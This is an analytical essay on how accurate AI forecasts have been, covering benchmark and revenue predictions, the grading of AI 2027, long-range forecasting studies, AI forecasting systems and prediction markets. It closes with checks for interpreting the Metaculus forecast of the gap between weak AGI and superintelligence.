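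| RE-Bench, open-ended problems in machine learning | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Respondents expected about 95% of the actual improvement on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, about three quarters on OSWorld and a little over half on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected almost twice the actual gain. Epoch AI suggests that respondents underestimated progress on Cybench because some did not extend the existing trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

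A smaller group of enthusiasts instead overestimated progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark that most people expected to last much longer. The median forecast of 15 users who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, with quartiles of 52% and 78.5%. The actual best performance was 40.7%, well below the lower quartile.

The LEAP panel expected much slower AI progress than occurred. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI passed 32% a year early and had almost reached 97% by September 2026. Epoch AI's result for the end of 2025 confirms Todd's figure of about 40% for that date.

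Todd's figure for LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests AI on difficult programming problems, is harder to confirm. Late in 2025, the median LEAP expert forecast a best score of 14% on the benchmark's hard set in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Todd says AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. According to a reader's comment, the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five correct answers, 53% would be eight, and one lucky solution adds almost seven points. Even the lower figure matches the experts' forecast for 2030, and the institute says the 2026 result can't now be below 33%.

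Todd is also slightly too hard on the panel over METR's time horizons. He writes that most forecasters expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached it in April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The reading of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which appeared on METR's chart on 8 May, exceeded only the public's median. Experts and superforecasters still probably expected progress to be too slow, since the horizon had doubled from about 1.5 hours within three weeks of the survey's start and more than seven months of the year remained.

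That question is also an exception to Todd's finding that superforecasters underestimated AI the most, because their forecast for the end of 2026 was slightly higher than the experts'. But the institute found that experts expected more progress on most questions where the groups disagreed, which is consistent with the 2022 tournament.

People close to the measurements make the same kind of mistake. In January 2026, a researcher who now works at METR forecast AI's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. Within weeks she decided that the forecast was far too low, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In the summer she concluded that this prediction had failed too, but she admits in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the case was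 more ambiguous than she first thought.

Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too low, and both probably apply to many other people. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in percentage points, whereas he now considers doubling from 2% to 4% as large a step as doubling from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points next time will forecast far too little progress once the score starts to climb.

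### Revenue, use and public attention

Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue by more than almost anything else. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only about $19 billion.

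The error was smaller the following year. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. His own median forecast for leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, may be too high.

High revenue does not mean that AI has spread through the economy equally fast. Most LEAP forecasters expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Their forecast was too low, but the difference was within the range that Todd, for one, had considered likely. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he thinks they were right, though a forecast of no visible change is usually safe over a year or two.

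Public concern grew less than forecasters expected. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* was furthest off on a similar measure. People who follow AI every day may overestimate how much attention others pay to it.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a single imagined future in detail, so its writers at the AI Futures Project can compare the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. A pace of 50% would mean that the real world took two months to cover what the scenario covers in one. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace in 2025 at about 65%. At that rate, developments that the scenario places a year after publication would take about 18 months.

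The parts of this figure vary widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind the scenario, which had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The group's best actual result was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), gave higher scores of 80% for Opus 4.1 and 82% for a newer Claude model at the end of September. The two figures for Opus 4.1 probably differ because companies often report results from more than one way of running a benchmark.

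The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the scenario's forecast you use. METR's 80% horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's computer model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error.

The overall score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged the scores within each category and then across categories, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and it did not want one subject to count for almost half of the result. This gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

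In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, the figure Todd quotes. Some of the increase may come from a change in the list of predictions. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the predictions about computing power in late 2025. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario came out. One of the graders explained on Second Thoughts that the scenario scores so badly on that measure more because of this revision than because of slow growth since then.

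Progress ran at 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, but the scenario still came closer to events than most forecasts from 2025. Its writers had called it one of the more likely futures, and their median dates were later than the scenario's. The graded part covers only the period before AI takes over AI research, so it tests the group's view of how soon the takeoff might start but provides very little evidence about how long one would last.

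Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that something they expected in six months would happen in six to 18, which is up to three times as long. If the same ratio applied to a five-year forecast, the delay could be ten years. The leaders and the LEAP panel also disagree by far more than a few months. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

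Many public predictions about AI can't be properly scored because they come without probabilities. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by an investor, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate could be impressive or poor depending on how bold the predictions were, which the count doesn't show.

### The direction of error by type of question

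Nobody has scored all these subjects with one method, so the sizes in this table are not directly comparable.

| Type of question | Usual direction of error | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low | From almost nothing to 20 points in the 2025 survey, and several years for LEAP |
| Company revenue | Too low | Actual revenue up to 1.9 times the forecast |
| Use at work | Slightly too low | Actual share 1.4 times the forecast |
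| Public concern | Too high | Forecast about three times the actual share |
| Economic effects | None clear so far | Most expected no large effect yet, and none has appeared |
| Dates of milestones | Often too early before 2021 and too late since | Two years for 80% on FrontierMath |

Forecasts of dates are the most relevant to the linked questions, but their record is the hardest to interpret. By mid-2021, Metaculus users had given 11 AI milestones at least a 25% chance of having happened. The midpoints of the probability ranges implied that about seven should have happened, but only four had. A 2016 survey, which asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, did better. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the researchers' forecasts as a whole to be "just right".

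Events in mathematics have since suggested that many forecast dates were far too late. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians could take several years to confirm the proof, but if it holds up, the forecast was 28 years too late. LEAP had asked about the same prizes in August and September 2025, and its *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts among the respondents. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. A solution in 2026 would give that forecast a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though the solution came 14 years before the deadline.

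These results include no questions about the date of AGI, because a date question can't be scored until it resolves. The weak-AGI forecast from early 2024 had a median date of 14 April 2026, which passed with the question still open. That alone doesn't make the forecast a miss, because half of all good forecasts should have a median date that passes before the event, and the judges could still decide that an existing system had met the tests earlier. If the question resolves in September 2027, the median from early 2024 will have been about 17 months too early and the median from July 2026 almost a year too late.

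## How far a track record carries over to other questions

Forecasters with good records on benchmark scores and company revenue have shown they can predict these a year or two ahead. The gap question is about the unknown length of time between weak AGI, which hasn't happened yet, and human-level AI. A good record on other questions is a reason to trust the gap forecast only if the same methods work on both.

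### Why the first answers come early

By mid-2021, Metaculus had 41 questions about the date of some AI development, and seven had resolved. A date question normally resolves when the event happens, so most of the questions about late developments were still open. Six of the seven resolved developments came earlier than the crowd's median, and five came before its lower quartile, but such a sample can make the crowd seem to have underestimated the pace of progress even if it didn't.

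A perfect crowd would produce much the same pattern. Suppose each of 41 events has a constant chance of happening every month, and the crowd correctly gives all of them a median of ten years. After two years, about five will have happened. All five will have happened well before the median, and before the lower quartile of just over four years.

The same effect will favour people who expect a short gap between weak AGI and superintelligence. If weak AGI arrives in 2027, someone who forecast a two-year gap could be proved right by 2029. Someone who forecast 20 years could be proved wrong at any time before 2047, but not proved right until then. In the meantime, only people who forecast shorter gaps could point to a success.

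### Forecasts that researchers checked after 25 years

Most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, with supporters citing old forecasts that came true and skeptics citing embarrassing failures. A proper experiment on forecasts of ten years or more would take at least ten years.

Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters were as good at distinguishing what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. But 300 days is only about ten months, and the upper quartile of the gap forecast is almost ten years.

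*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on longer periods. A group of 13 people in 1988 and a group of 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better.

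| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate forecast gives every case the same probability, the share of cases in which a change happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so it is a demanding standard. The nuclear experts still beat it comfortably at 25 years. They gave an average of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers in that time and 9% to the rest. On border questions, expertise made no difference, and the forecasters' advantage over the base rate shrank from about a third at five years to about an eighth at 25.

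The forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, so a hurried forecast isn't necessarily worthless. But Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers during the period, and the researchers accept that a sceptic could call the questions easy and the period calm.

AI is much harder to forecast from past cases. A nuclear expert in 1997 could ask whether a country had a weapons programme and felt threatened, and could look at what earlier countries in that position had done. There is no comparable record for estimating how often superintelligence follows weak AGI within 28 months.

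The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, and its results show how a good record can mislead. The nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the experts would have scored worse than the others. Forecasters who dismiss a very fast takeoff could likewise have an excellent record for years and then be badly wrong about the event that matters most.

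### What a careful forecaster has to gain

Metaculus may not score the gap question for decades, so a user who wants to rank higher on the leaderboards gains more from making quick forecasts on many questions that resolve soon than from spending a weekend reading about AI takeoff.

On some questions, forecasters don't face even a distant penalty for one kind of error. On Metaculus, 168 users together give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. If humans do go extinct, no forecaster will be alive to lose points for giving too low a figure.

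Few people seem to return to the gap question. It had 332 forecasters and 49 comments in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page that collects related questions. Both numbers were the same at the end of October. A year later it had 51 comments, while the weak-AGI question had 682. On the same list, a question about the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 had attracted 755 forecasters, more than twice as many as the gap question, in much less time.

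Two new comments in a year suggest that many of the 357 forecasters have stopped following the question, which is probably a bigger weakness than their number. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging more people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years, but that each extra person helped less than the last. A crowd of 357 is large enough if its members think for themselves and update.

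Betting real money gives people a stronger reason to be careful, but it works badly when bets take years to settle. Suppose a market pays $1 if superintelligence arrives within 28 months of weak AGI, the price is 40 cents, and traders will wait ten years for the answer. In a bank at 4% interest, 40 cents would grow to 59 cents, so buying makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 59%. The opposite bet costs 60 cents, which would grow to 89 cents, so it makes sense only for someone who puts the chance below 11%. Traders with estimates between 11% and 59% have no reason to bet, so they don't move the price. If the answer came after one year, that range would be only 38% to 42%.

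### How many separate tests there have been

The 64 yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's record on AI are not independent tests. A new training method can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks at once, so a crowd that fails to foresee it gets a dozen questions wrong for the same reason.

If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ between its errors, the average error on n questions varies as much as the average on n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions would. The 64 questions then count as about 9 if ρ is 0.1, and about 3 if ρ is 0.3. Adding questions doesn't help much because this number can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a thousand questions would count as fewer than ten if ρ is 0.1.

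Nobody has measured the correlation ρ for AI questions, but even a small value changes what the record suggests about bias. By mid-2021, 11 developments had occurred, compared with the roughly 17 that the crowd's forecasts implied. If the crowd was well calibrated and the questions were independent, a shortfall like this had only a 2.5% chance. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance is roughly 18%, so the shortfall is no reason to suspect a bias.

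Forecasts since 2022, which have mostly been too low, raise the same problem. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in September OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Forecasting researchers disagree about what such misses mean.

Some people count the missed AI forecasts as a single large miss. Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, and if all AI abilities rise together, one unexpectedly fast period can make every forecast that covers it wrong. On this view, forecasters should now do about as well on AI as on other subjects, even if AI progress doesn't slow down, because new forecasts would start from today's faster pace and would be too high about as often as too low.

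Others think that forecasters' usual method fails on AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances, which works better on most subjects than reasoning from a grand theory. In AI, people with a grand theory may have done better, especially those who took seriously the scaling laws, which describe the regular relationship between a model's performance and the computing power used to train it.

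The second view has the better evidence so far, because forecasters had several chances to adjust and were still too low. As late as the summer of 2026, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that an AI would win that season's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI won it in September. But respondents to the AI Digest survey were almost exactly right about two benchmarks in 2025, and before 2021 the crowd's forecasts were, if anything, too high.

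Even if readers knew that forecasters were biased, they wouldn't know how to correct the gap forecast, because the correction depends on the kind of bias. If forecasters expect both weak AGI and superintelligence three years too late, the gap between them is still right. If AI progresses twice as fast as they expect, a forecast gap of 28 months should be 14. If they underestimate progress on exams and programming but are right about robots and medicine, weak AGI will come sooner than they expect but superintelligence won't, so the gap should be longer.

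### What AI forecasters can add

An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside a program that has it search for information, split up the research and combine several attempts. AIs took first, second and fifth place in the summer Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times reports that a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions.

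How close bots are to professional forecasters is still in dispute. *AI forecasting in 2026* (May 2026), a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus, found that teams of professionals had beaten teams of the best bots in every comparison. Most earlier claims that bots had matched humans are unreliable, according to the review, because they came from questions about past events. The answer may have been in the model's training data, or the model may find it on a web page with the wrong date, and telling the model to pretend it doesn't have the answer doesn't work well.

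The July analysis used ForecastBench, a running comparison of human and AI forecasters. On some questions, forecasters are given the current price from a prediction market or forecasting site. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anyone improved on that price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August, and 442 of them did worse than the price. At the usual 5% threshold, about 26 of 527 forecasters with no skill of their own would appear to beat the price by luck. After allowing for this, Dominus found nobody who beat it. The best humans and the best AIs may therefore be equal on these questions partly because both stay close to a good price, and no such price exists for the gap between weak AGI and human-level AI.

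Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest forecast periods. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point is easy to accept. The Metaculus Cup also covers only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge on questions that take years to resolve. Competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

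AI forecasters can answer long-range questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test question about whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One system read 212 sources in five minutes and gave 7%. Another gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement suggests the systems are competent, but all three may have read the same articles and reasoned from the same history of failed cold vaccines. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the three answers are worth only one and a half independent ones.

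Some evidence also suggests that AI forecasters do badly on subjects like AI takeoff. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) studied quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course, as an epidemic does, and found that more capable models forecast them worse than weaker ones. AI progress would follow a similar pattern if a feedback loop in AI research sped up until it ran out of chips. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that models' accuracy depends heavily on a question's subject and wording, and that giving models news articles made some forecasts worse. One cause was "definition drift", in which a model gradually substitutes a different meaning for the one in the question, which is an obvious danger with a term like "weak AGI".

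### Forecasts that begin with "if"

The gap question is conditional because it covers what will happen if weak AGI arrives. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. Newer systems are probably better. The institute's researchers still expected them to trail the best human forecasters in November 2026, and were preparing a new test.

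Asking an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help much either. The same researchers say the forecaster raises its probabilities on every AI question without working out what a world with such rapid progress would be like.

A correct conditional forecast is also easy to misread. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. In the fast case, there is an 80% chance of weak AGI by 2028 and a 70% chance that superintelligence follows within 28 months. In the slow case, the chances are 20% and 10%. Before anyone knows which case is true, the chance that superintelligence follows within 28 months is 40%. If weak AGI does arrive by 2028, that chance rises to 58%, because the fast case has become more likely.

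The milestone changes the forecast in this example without causing anything, so a pass by a specially trained system should hardly move it.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are trying to measure how well AI forecasters separate causes from mere signs. They use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times. This can show whether a forecaster understands conditions in a game, but nobody can replay the arrival of weak AGI to check whether 28 months is right.

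### Markets on the gap

Stories about money made on prediction markets are a poor guide to AGI forecasts. Hindustan Times mentions a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Luck can hardly explain all of that gain, though we hear about him because he won. But he can only have made his money on questions that resolved within those seven months.

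Real-money markets also need outcomes that the losing side will accept. This is easy for an election but hard for superintelligence. Traders could instead bet on whether a company will announce that it has built AGI, which is much easier to settle. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. The question resolved as "no" without anybody judging whether GPT-5 was AGI. Forecasts on such a question depend partly on what companies want to say in public, and a company could have legal or commercial reasons to make the claim early or never.

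Manifold, where people bet play money, can be more relaxed about outcomes. The table compares two of its markets with the Metaculus question.

| | Start of the wait | End of the wait | How people settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus gap question | Weak AGI | AI that matches the best people at every task | Written criteria |
| Manifold takeoff market | The first AGI | Superintelligence that also causes major disruption, all within six months | General consensus on what counts as AGI |
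| Manifold poll market | Most voters in a monthly poll say AGI exists | Most voters in a similar poll say superintelligence exists | The votes |

The takeoff market is Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, which had about 20 traders. They put 20% on a fast takeoff before 2030 and 84% on one after 2030 or never, which adds up to 104%. With so few traders and only play money at stake, nobody had corrected the error.

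The poll market on Manifold is about whether six months or fewer will pass between the two votes. Neither poll defines its main term. When the market opened, a third of voters already thought that weak AGI existed, and the trend suggested a majority by February 2025. The market's outcome will depend on how quickly Manifold's users change their minds, and they could take a year to recognise a superintelligence or call an ordinary chatbot one. A 30% price on this market, a Metaculus median of 28 months and a real-money price on a company's announcement would be forecasts of three different things, so averaging them would make no sense.

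### How much the gap forecast says

One way to judge the gap forecast is to compare it with the forecast of somebody who knows almost nothing. That person might use a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to every doubling of the wait, so that one to two months is as likely as two to four months, or 100 to 200 months. The distribution needs a shortest and a longest possible wait. These limits are arbitrary, so the table shows several choices.

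| Forecast or spread (months) | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | 9.4 | 34.5 | 124 |
| Metaculus, autumn 2026 | 8.45 | 28.1 | 117 |
| One month to 50 years | 4.9 | 24.5 | 121 |
| One month to 100 years | 5.9 | 34.6 | 204 |
| Six months to 50 years | 19 | 60 | 190 |
| One day to 50 years | 0.4 | 4.4 | 52 |

Spreading probability evenly on a log scale from one month to 50 years gives a forecast very close to the crowd's. The crowd puts half of its probability on a gap of between 8.45 and 117 months, and the even spread puts 41% there. If the true gap is in that range, the crowd will have given the range only about 1.2 times as much probability as someone who simply ruled out gaps of under a month and over 50 years.

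The crowd may still know something, because people with good arguments for both a short gap and a long one could reasonably end up with the same wide forecast. The close match also depends on the range, as the other rows show. Someone who took a wait of one day seriously would have a median of about four months, so the crowd has at least judged a nearly instant takeoff unlikely. It has also left some room for a wait of more than 50 years, which three of the four spreads rule out.

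But the median of 28 months depends heavily on the range of waits that people are willing to consider. The median more than doubles when the shortest wait is raised from one month to six, without any new information about AI.

With a forecast this wide, the median remaining wait also grows quickly as time passes without superintelligence. Suppose 28 months go by after weak AGI arrives. Half of the original probability is left, and half of that lies beyond 117 months, so there is now an even chance of waiting at least another 89 months. Anyone who plans around "about two years after weak AGI" should expect the estimate to move many years later if that date passes without superintelligence.

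### Whether to use such a forecast

One reason to defer to the crowd is that the alternatives are poor. A reader who ignores the forecast still has to plan for some gap, and will probably rely on a hunch or the last persuasive essay they read. Reading more arguments may not settle the matter. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more worried about AI at the start, and neither group changed the other's views much. The crowd's forecast gives some weight to both camps, and its width gives anyone who feels sure a reason to reconsider.

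The case for ignoring the forecast is that it comes from a few hundred people, most of whom may not have thought about the question for years, and is close to what one person could write down in a minute. They have no track record on similar questions and little to lose by being wrong. A figure like 28.1 months looks like a measurement and will mislead people if quoted without its quartiles. The forecast also can't help with the decisions that depend on it most, such as those of a government that needs to know whether it will have one year or ten.

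The case for ignoring the median is stronger than the case for ignoring the quartiles, which are hard to improve on and at least discourage plans that work only for one length of gap. For other forecasts of this kind, five checks are worth making in this order, because failing an early one can make the rest unnecessary:

1. Read the definitions of the events. A forecast that starts from an Atari game is of little use to someone who wants to know what follows automated research.
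2. Find out who will settle the question, on what evidence, and when. If the answer depends on a vote or a press release, treat it as a forecast of the vote or the press release.
3. Look for scored forecasts on the same subject over a similar period, and count separate surprises instead of questions. If there are none, general forecasting skill is the only support.
4. Compare the forecast with others that limit it. A contradiction shows that at least one is wrong, and a large one is a reason to use neither until somebody explains it.
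5. Compare the quartiles with a few log-uniform spreads. If they are close to one with sensible limits, use the range and don't build a plan on the median.
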